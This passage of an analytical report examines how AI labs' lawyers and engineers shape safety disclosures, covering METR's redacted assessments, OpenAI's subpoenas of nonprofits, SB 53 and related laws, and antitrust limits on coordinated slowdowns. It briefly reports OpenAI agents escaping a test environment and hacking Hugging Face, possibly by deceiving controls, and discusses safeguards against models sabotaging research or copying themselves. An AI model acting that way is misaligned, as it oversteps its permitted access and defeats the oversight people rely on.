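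The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier see only what they need for a narrow study and must get approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can make them remove information in certain categories, but they may say publicly whether they thought a removal was justified. METR is in the top tier, which has much the same publication rights as the middle tier but far more access.

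The six METR employees normally cannot see customer data, privileged legal material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic withholds the architecture because assessors also work with its rivals, but can share it with specific approval. The six work under an enforceable contract and separately from their METR colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company decides whether material belongs in a category it can redact.

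OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research tests models for deception, and Transluce and Goodfire study what happens inside models.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of staff who assess risk, with named exclusions | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
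| Veto over publication | None | None; assessors publish independently |
| Redaction | Within set categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information |
| Delay | None reported | OpenAI can request one |

OpenAI's power over redaction looks broader, because almost everything an assessor sees inside a lab is ordinarily confidential. A delay it requests could be harmless or serious, depending on the date. If an assessor finds a fault a week before launch, a 30-day delay to fix it may protect users, but delaying only the report by that long means customers get the model before the warning. Having four assessors is an advantage, because they use different methods and one may catch what another misses.

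### What readers of METR's report could not see

METR's first large assessment at Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, so it began before the new arrangement. Its terms gave Anthropic no veto but let the company redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the material could help other developers move faster.

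Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before late 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The range is wide enough that readers need the evidence to decide how worried to be. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgment much more than was ideal.

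The company also redacts its own reports. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A lawyer could defend the public wording as accurate, but it conveys a confidence that the private report lacked, and an engineer would treat 1.97 with a large margin of error as two. It isn't known who chose the wording.

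METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to 春夏冬, METR had written in an October review that, after seeing the unredacted examples of past misbehaviour, it thought some risks were higher and Anthropic's monitoring weaker than the public information implied. METR recommended publishing four of the redacted items. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut the October review but did neither.

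Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment on November 27, 2026. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on December 4, citing commercial sensitivity, and conceded that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), in a reply of the same day and the same title, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted commercial sensitivity as a reason not to publish the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by December 11. His argument is a good one, since Anthropic has already shown the evidence to METR in confidence, although a committee of politicians may find it harder than six people under contract to keep the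 material secret.

### What the lawyers still decide

Under these arrangements, company lawyers still draft the confidentiality terms for staff and assessors, advise on whether to demand that a post come down, and judge whether an employee's report meets the conditions for protection in SB 53. If they wrongly judge a report unprotected, the company could be sued, so they have some reason to treat doubtful cases as protected. Most employees will never go to court to find out what they may disclose, and will probably go by what the company tells them.

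Engineers and lawyers share decisions about redaction. Engineers know whether a training detail would help a competitor, and lawyers ordinarily interpret the contract's categories. Government affairs staff may then have to defend the result, as Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland did to Byrne.

The exclusion of privileged material gives counsel the most discretion. If a lawyer commissions an investigation into why a model misbehaved, the report may be privileged, in which case METR couldn't see it. Unlike the states in the Instagram case, METR can't ask a judge to test a claim of privilege. It can say publicly how much access it had, but it may not know that a report exists. Anthropic could reduce this risk by promising to give assessors the technical findings of every such investigation.

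## Who speaks for the company on regulation?

A lab's government affairs staff and lawyers argue its case on regulation, while its researchers publish evidence of the dangers that regulation addresses. In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers demanded documents from nonprofits that had criticised the company, including one that had worked on a California safety law. One of OpenAI's team leaders objected in public.

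### OpenAI and SB 53

OpenAI's policy staff preferred a single set of federal rules to SB 53, the California law on safety frameworks and whistleblowers. During the negotiations, the company sent Governor Gavin Newsom's office a letter urging California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a US federal agency or joined an international framework such as the EU's AI Code of Practice (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*).

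OpenAI had already signed the EU code, so it would probably have qualified at once. Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time staff, had worked on the bill. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, argued that the change could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from key requirements. Newsom signed the bill in late September without the change. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, then wrote that the company had "worked to improve" SB 53, and Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said OpenAI "did not oppose" it.

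Kwon's statement is defensible only if asking for an exemption doesn't count as opposition. OpenAI's argument about duplicate paperwork was fair, at least for the EU code, which also requires developers to write safety frameworks and report serious incidents. An agreement to let a federal agency test models is a poor substitute, because a company could honour it and still publish no framework.

### What the subpoenas asked for

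A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and a party to a lawsuit can serve one on outsiders. Encode had filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit that supported some of his arguments against OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI subpoenaed both Encode and Calvin. In August 2025, while legislators were still debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy brought Calvin his subpoena as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

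Kwon later published the nine requests, which thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, transcribes. Six concerned Musk, organisations that OpenAI suspected of working with him, or bids to buy OpenAI. The other three went much further and asked for:

- the names of all Encode's funders, with amounts and dates
- all documents about OpenAI's governance and structure, and any possible changes to them
- all documents about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI

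Calvin said the demands covered his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Anyone who had told Encode in confidence why whistleblowers needed protection would have had reason to worry.

At least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Field's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025) reports that OpenAI asked one of them, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, about two other California bills. One was SB 1047, a safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and the other might have barred OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company.

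Tyler Johnston is the founder and only employee of another recipient, the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. He said he would have gladly told OpenAI that Musk didn't fund him, and that his group had brought in less than $75,000 the year before. OpenAI instead asked for all the group's funding sources and all its documents on OpenAI's governance. Johnston said that in practice this meant a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring. His group's report on the company, *The OpenAI Files*, drew on confidential conversations with former staff.

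Neither group handed over everything OpenAI wanted. Encode refused to provide any documents, and Johnston's lawyers told him he didn't have to produce them all. Responding to the subpoena would have cost Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars if lawyers hadn't helped it for free. Johnston said that every insurer he approached for legal cover turned him down, and that at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

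### Kwon's defence

Kwon called the subpoena to Encode "a routine step in litigation". He said Encode had inserted itself into the lawsuit without fully disclosing its funding, and OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He said the same question arose with the other nonprofits, because they had campaigned against the restructuring. The request for "all" documents on SB 53 was standard wording, he said, and the two sides' lawyers would then negotiate a narrower request.

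Lawyers often start with broad requests and narrow them later, but Calvin said OpenAI never replied to Encode's written objection, which would mean nobody narrowed these requests. Kwon described the lawyers' exchanges as civil, and said Encode's counsel had denied having some of the material and refused to respond about the rest.

Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, noted that Encode's brief already included information about its funding. He also said three of the other recipients had filed no brief in Musk's case. The groups he knew of had all campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. Page had worked with several of them on the Not For Private Gain campaign, so he was not neutral, but anyone can check these points against the court record. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field it was "really hard" to see how the funding question was relevant to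 the lawsuit.

The journalist Timothy Lee suggested a less sinister explanation, that OpenAI had hired aggressive outside lawyers and failed to supervise them. Kwon's account gives this some support, because he had to ask the outside law firm about the deputy's visit. The firm told him that it had used its standard vendor and that someone had called Calvin ahead of time. OpenAI's managers may not have chosen the wording of the requests, but Kwon, a senior executive, had the text by then and defended it.

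### What the court decided

In a related dispute, the court did limit OpenAI's demands for documents. It had held in July 2025 that documents about Musk's $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI were relevant, and Quartz reported that OpenAI relied on that order when it sought records from Meta. Musk had reportedly tried to involve Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in the offer. Meta objected that the request was "overly burdensome" because the company had not joined the bid (Fortune, 2025).

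In August the court said it was reconsidering its decision, "having seen the scope of the discovery" OpenAI was attempting. On August 29 a magistrate judge blocked further discovery on Musk's offer and Meta's role in it for the time being, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025).

Calvin cited the judge's criticism in his own defence. The judge did think OpenAI was asking for too much, but the ruling didn't cover the nonprofits, and no ruling on the subpoenas they received is publicly known. Kwon said in October that discovery had closed. So it is still unclear whether OpenAI had any right to Encode's documents on SB 53.

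MLex's *OpenAI defenses in Musk lawsuit over nonprofit status narrowed by US judge* (2025) quotes Judge Gonzalez Rogers as saying that both Musk and OpenAI "have repeatedly over-litigated this case". Musk, OpenAI and Meta could all afford to litigate, but Grimmelmann pointed out that a nonprofit would face heavy legal fees whether it answered a subpoena or asked a judge to cancel it.

### Joshua Achiam's objection

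Calvin published his account on October 10, 2025. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded publicly the same day. His team's job was to promote the company's stated mission of benefiting all of humanity. He wrote in a personal capacity, at what he called "possibly a risk to my whole career", and said that "this doesn't seem great".

Achiam took no position on SB 53 and agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI. He worried that the company could become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He recalled the exit agreements of 2024, which he considered OpenAI's worst crisis so far, and concluded that the company would lose people's trust if it even seemed to be targeting "the little guy". He argued that power goes wrong through many small, borderline choices that nobody challenges. A litigator could defend each of the nine requests separately, but Achiam was considering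 their combined effect on people outside the company.

He was too late to affect the subpoenas if discovery had already closed, as Kwon said. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded his team and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. He became the company's "chief futurist" and studied how AI would change the world. OpenAI called the change a routine reorganisation, Data Phoenix reported.

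Achiam also testified in the Musk trial, where he recalled Musk insulting him during an argument about AI safety. On July 8 he announced that he would leave OpenAI on July 24, after nine years there. *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职* (秦, 2026) quotes him as saying there was no particular reason and he had been thinking about it for a long time.

None of this shows that OpenAI punished him. He kept a senior title for nine months after his post, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists his exit among several from the company's safety and alignment teams. But he lost the team whose job description gave him a reason to speak up. Whatever OpenAI intended, colleagues deciding whether to criticise the lawyers may have noticed that loss.

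### Should a company have one position?

A legislator negotiating a bill needs to know what the company will accept, and can't bargain with a thousand researchers who disagree with one another. Litigators have a duty to their client and can't give up a good argument just because some engineers dislike it. Lawyers also have reason to worry about researchers' public comments, because in US courts what employees say about matters within their job can count as evidence against their employer.

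Kwon said OpenAI's employees were free to disagree with the company's official position, and pointed to the debate over SB 1047, when the company had told them they could sign a petition in favour of the bill. This policy is more tolerant than many companies'. But it covers opinions about legislation, and Achiam evidently wasn't sure that it also covered criticism of the lawyers.

The opposing view is that a company misleads the public if it warns of dangers in its technology and then lobbies against rules to address them. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, praised the company's system cards and some of its safety research, but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work". Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, suspected that almost nobody there knew about tactics like the subpoenas. If he is right, researchers may have earned the company goodwill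 that helped its lobbyists, without knowing how the lobbyists used it.

A company can sincerely believe that a danger is serious and that a particular bill is badly written. It is fair to accuse the company of misleading people when it asks to be excused from a rule without offering a comparable alternative. OpenAI's letter to Newsom is a mixed case, because the EU code was comparable but the federal agreements were not. The subpoenas are harder to excuse, because OpenAI didn't need to read Encode's messages to decide what it thought of SB 53.

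At Anthropic the official position is closer to the researchers' warnings, partly because Dario Amodei, a scientist, sets out much of it himself. In the summer of 2026 the company did not sign an industry letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic published its own statement three days later, warning that models could help with cyberattacks or biological attacks but denying that it had ever called for a ban. This is consistent with what its safety staff publish, but it also suits a company that sells access to closed models, so the consistency alone doesn't show that safety was the motive.

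Meta's case shows how little outsiders can learn from a company's official position. In 2021 the company denied that it buried research, but by 2023 lawyers were advising its researchers to remove findings. A legislator still relying on the denial would not have known about that advice.

### Have staff changed their companies' positions?

In early 2026 nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They urged both companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen restrictions on its use of their models, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI still accepted a contract for any lawful use. It later added the wording on surveillance of Americans, but by then it was also facing public criticism, so it is unclear whether the staff influenced the change.

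A much broader group signed "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28, 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, all employees of companies building advanced models. The letter said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The signatories were particularly concerned about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control.

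The letter put little pressure on employers because it did not ask any company to slow down. According to experts cited in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), a lab that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals, which explains why staff appealed to Washington. Some signatories were people a staff letter would normally try to persuade, including Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment.

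OpenAI responded with a cautious statement, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*. The company said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work on the tools.

Company leaders went further in the autumn. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In November Amodei set out proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and The Next Web reported a separate plan from Altman and Greg Brockman.

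| | Who would act | What they would do | Would labs have to slow down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff letter, July | The US government, with other countries | Develop the tools for a slowdown | No |
| Amodei, November | US lawmakers and regulators | Require risk assessments and outside testing, and block risky training | Yes, perhaps for 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next |
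| Altman and Brockman, November | The labs, by agreement | Set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability | Yes, if a lab reached a limit without adequate safeguards |

Amodei's plan goes well beyond the letter because it would give the government power over individual companies, though he opposes a general pause. Altman and Brockman also proposed limits that the letter had not requested, but those limits depend on the labs' agreement. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI would now accept a binding state law more readily than it accepted SB 53.

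The letter may not have caused the leaders' proposals that followed it. Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism on June 4, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On July 21, a week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, which could have alarmed both staff and executives. The letter may still have made it easier for leaders to call for limits, because they could point to support inside rival companies. Private messages from that summer might show whether the letter changed anyone's mind.

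The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements provides better evidence of staff influence. Achiam remembers colleagues "snapping into action" to correct the mistake. But the company acted only after Vox published the story, and the staff were asking it to give up very little.

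## How does the law shape what companies promise and agree on safety?

Until recently, a US lab that broke its own safety framework risked bad press and angry staff. Since January 1, 2026, California has also been able to fine the lab. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules. A sentence that an engineer wrote to guide colleagues can now be the basis of a government lawsuit, so lawyers have much more reason to care about its wording.

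### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and take in over $500 million a year. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the point at which a model's abilities become dangerous and the safeguards that then apply, but each company sets both itself. Companies must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and can do so in the system card.

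A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. A company can defend a statement as reasonable and made in good faith, but the law has no such defence for breaking the framework, so a company that misreads its framework in good faith could still be fined.

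New York and Illinois copied much of California's SB 53. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. An early version of SB 53 also required annual independent audits from 2030 and "specific detail" about testing, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but legislators removed both requirements. Late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. New York cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

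Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In the version the state senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor see unredacted documents and bars the company from linking the auditor's fee to the result. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", and the company publishes a redacted copy of the report.

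Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show they comply by signing a code of practice, which commits them to write a framework, follow it and give it to the AI Office.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
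| Report serious incidents within | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| If life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Outside check | Not required | Not required | Annual audit | Outside evaluation expected, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

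The state fines are tiny for companies of this size. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, Gallagher notes that Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, a company takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. The maximum European fine would be $600 million. Lawyers also have reason to worry about negligence suits, because a finding that a company broke its own safety rules would help anyone suing it.

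### When does the clock start?

In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when a company learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. If engineers have that evidence on Monday morning and lawyers take a week to decide whether the event fits the definition, the company misses the deadline on Thursday. California counts from "discovering" the incident, so a lawyer could argue that the period starts only when the company has concluded that one occurred. New York's law mentions a formal determination "or" a reasonable belief, so a lawyer could make the same argument there.

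The definition of an incident is narrow, and engineers and lawyers could easily disagree about it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are not known to have injured anyone, and the damage was presumably far below California's $1 billion threshold. The hack would then count as an incident only if the agents used deception to get around OpenAI's controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring out that behaviour would not count.

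An engineer may see an escape from a locked-down test environment as an obvious case. A lawyer could reply that the agents exploited a software flaw without deceiving anyone. The public may never learn which view OpenAI took, because California exempts incident reports from its public records law.

### One promise in two wordings

Suppose a lab wants to promise that its models won't help people make biological weapons. An engineer might write, "Outside experts will send the model 500 requests for such help. If it gives usable help more than five times, we will not release it." A lawyer might prefer, "We assess biological risks before significant releases and apply the safeguards we consider appropriate."

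| What an outsider might ask | Engineer's wording | Lawyer's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company do the test? | There must be 500 results | Almost any assessment would do |
| Did the model fail? | Yes, if it helped six times or more | No result counts as a failure |
| Could the company release it anyway? | Not without changing the promise | Yes, if it considers the safeguards appropriate |
| What would prove a breach? | The count and the release date | Evidence of what managers really thought |

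The lawyer can reasonably object that, under the engineer's version, a company could fail a test with a model no worse than one it had already released. A model that gives usable help 1% of the time will do so an average of five times in 500 requests, but by chance it will exceed the limit in about 38% of tests.

The engineer's version also has a loophole, because it sets no limit on how often the company may repeat the test. A model that gives usable help 2% of the time has about a 6.5% chance of passing a single test. If the company can run the test three times and report the best result, the chance rises to about 18%, so an outsider would need to see every attempt.

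Gallagher describes real cases of both kinds. In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit wasn't meant for coding models. Publishing a numerical limit let outsiders spot the problem straight away, but didn't prevent the release.

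Google's framework instead promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google's updated Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model applied to the update, and later that it had run additional ones. The jump looks material to most people, but under the framework's wording Google can argue that a reasoning score is a poor measure of danger.

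A company could combine the two approaches by setting a number and allowing exceptions, as long as it published its reasons before the release. SB 53 requires less. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The company could apparently raise the limit from five to ten on March 1, release the model on March 2 and explain the change on March 31.

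### GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over this kind of wording under SB 53 began within weeks. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that this rating required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. If so, OpenAI had broken its Preparedness Framework and possibly the law. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

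These safeguards apply when a company uses a model heavily in its own research, where a deceptive model could sabotage the work or copy itself elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and says OpenAI meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, and told Nolan that its Safety Advisory Group agreed.

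But OpenAI also acknowledges in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The card reports that US government testers saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours, while Irregular, a security company, found that it solved none of the challenges in its multi-stage attack scenarios. OpenAI's lawyers could therefore cite a condition that its engineers couldn't reliably measure.

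A second admission could matter more in court. OpenAI monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledges in the card that this would not adequately protect against the risks of internal deployment. If the Midas Project's reading of the framework is right, OpenAI has nearly admitted the breach.

Nathan Calvin of Encode said the documents looked unambiguous to him and criticised OpenAI for not updating the framework before the release. Gallagher reports that the blogger thezvi and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler also found the wording clear. All three are frequent critics of the company, and their agreement doesn't settle a legal question. The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

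OpenAI's lawyers can't have made the wording vague in response to SB 53, because the framework dates from April 2025, five months before the bill became law. But the law may have influenced how OpenAI later explained that wording. Before 2026, the company could have admitted that it had skipped a step and promised to do better. The same admission could now cost it $1 million and give plaintiffs a document to use against it, so calling the rule ambiguous is much safer.

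The argument resumed in July, after the Hugging Face hack. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project pointed out in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) that the agents had worked independently for days, and asked where the safeguards were. Those agents ran on newer models, so what they did doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February.

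Calvin and others also thought the hack met the framework's definition of Critical, a level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston agreed but noted a possible loophole. The threshold refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws the agents used were severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the rating. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, while it strengthened its safeguards.

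### The frameworks before and after the laws

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. It instead has a separate chapter of industry-wide recommendations, and Anthropic moved its commitments related to competitors into an appendix.

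Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic had published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law. According to Gallagher, the framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic therefore regards its detailed policy as voluntary and the much thinner framework as legally binding.

OpenAI has made the same division between its Preparedness Framework and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which says that risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's lifecycle. An engineer could read that as a plan to keep testing, but a lawyer would notice that "may" commits the company to nothing. A regulator therefore couldn't easily fault OpenAI for skipping an assessment halfway through training.

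Having two documents might not protect the companies as well as their lawyers hope. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The detailed policies fit that description too, so the attorney general could argue that they are enforceable whatever the companies call them. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding, but in July described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary, which shows that the question is unsettled. Even if the policies are voluntary, the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies to them.

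### Competition as an explanation

The companies wrote the thinner documents to comply with the laws. The laws are a weaker explanation for Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, because by February 2026 the company had already put its legal commitments in a separate document and had less to fear from leaving the promise in its voluntary one.

Anthropic's own explanation was competition. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". OpenAI had made a similar point in April 2025, before any of the state laws passed. It said it might "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025).

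Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gave a reason more related to testing. He said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If crossing a threshold means a ruinous delay, staff have a strong motive to find that the model hasn't crossed it. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. But his argument is a serious objection to the engineer's wording, because a precise limit depends on people measuring honestly.

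*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders were unconvinced and thought Anthropic had simply broken its commitments. Both explanations are probably partly right. Competition made the strict promises hard to keep, and the laws gave companies a reason to put as little as possible into the documents that regulators can enforce.

Audits alone won't fix this. Gallagher notes that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably find that it had complied, because the framework requires so little. Gallagher wants a system closer to accounting, where an independent body writes the standards that companies must meet. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued that SB 53 is better for not prescribing specific practices, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best ones. An independent standards body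 could partly answer that objection by updating its rules more often than a legislature does. But it would need engineers who understand the latest models, and most of them work for the labs.

### Why labs can't simply agree to slow down

If pausing alone would set any lab back too far, the labs could all agree to pause together, but their lawyers will warn them about the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Customers who lose money because of such an agreement can sue for three times their loss. Courts treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal almost automatically, and weigh the harms of most other agreements against their benefits.

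A safety motive is a weak defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers had banned competitive bidding because it thought price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous designs. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was unsafe. Labs that agreed to slow down because racing makes AI dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

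The US government has also sued companies for agreeing on when to introduce a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big US carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without a trial. The alleged delay harmed the public, whereas an AI pause would be meant to protect it. A court might well treat the two differently for that reason, but few lawyers would want their client to be the test case.

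Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, but Sam Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

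The subscribers' case is hard to prove. Companies can say or do the same thing without having agreed to it, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel behaviour alone isn't enough for a lawsuit to proceed. Antitrust law also generally protects rivals who jointly ask the government for a new law, even one that would limit competition. The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something, such as access to a better model that a lab held back because of the agreement.

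Even a weak lawsuit gives lawyers a reason to restrict what engineers say to friends at other labs. A safety researcher who messages a counterpart, "We'll hold our launch until you've finished your tests," may only be trying to be careful, but a plaintiff's lawyer would treat the message as direct evidence that competitors agreed on release dates.

### Which agreements are risky?

| What the labs do | Antitrust risk | Why |
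|---|---|---|
| Jointly ask Congress for limits | Low | The law protects petitions to the government |
| Warn each other about an attack or a security flaw | Low | It rarely affects prices or launch dates |
| Develop a common test for dangerous abilities | Low to moderate | Fairly safe if the test is open and optional, riskier if it keeps out smaller rivals |
| Announce, "We will pause if our rivals do" | Moderate | A court could see it as an invitation to agree |
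| Share unreleased capabilities and launch plans | High | Each lab could use the information to compete less |
| Agree to delay models or limit their abilities | Highest | Customers get less than competition would have given them |

Altman is therefore right about much of everyday safety work. Engineers can compare testing methods or warn a rival about a flaw without a waiver, as long as they stay away from prices and launch plans. Amodei's request makes more sense for the last two rows. The last row includes the capability limits that Altman and Greg Brockman want labs to agree on. The labs would probably also have to share information about unreleased models to check that each lab kept to the limits.

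For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked experts about an antitrust exemption. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. One good argument for their position is that rivals allowed to discuss launch dates for safety reasons can easily use the same meetings to protect their profits. Guidance also has a useful precedent from 2014, when the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Company lawyers could then cite that statement when engineers wanted to cooperate.

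However, companies can learn from guidance only how regulators are likely to act. Guidance couldn't have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit, because private plaintiffs don't need a regulator's permission to sue. Only Congress could block such claims under federal law. An act of Congress still wouldn't bind the European Commission, which enforces its own ban on anticompetitive agreements.

A binding law, such as the one Amodei outlined in November, would avoid most of these problems. If a statute required all the labs to wait, they would not need an agreement with one another.

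## Are release disputes mostly between lawyers and engineers?

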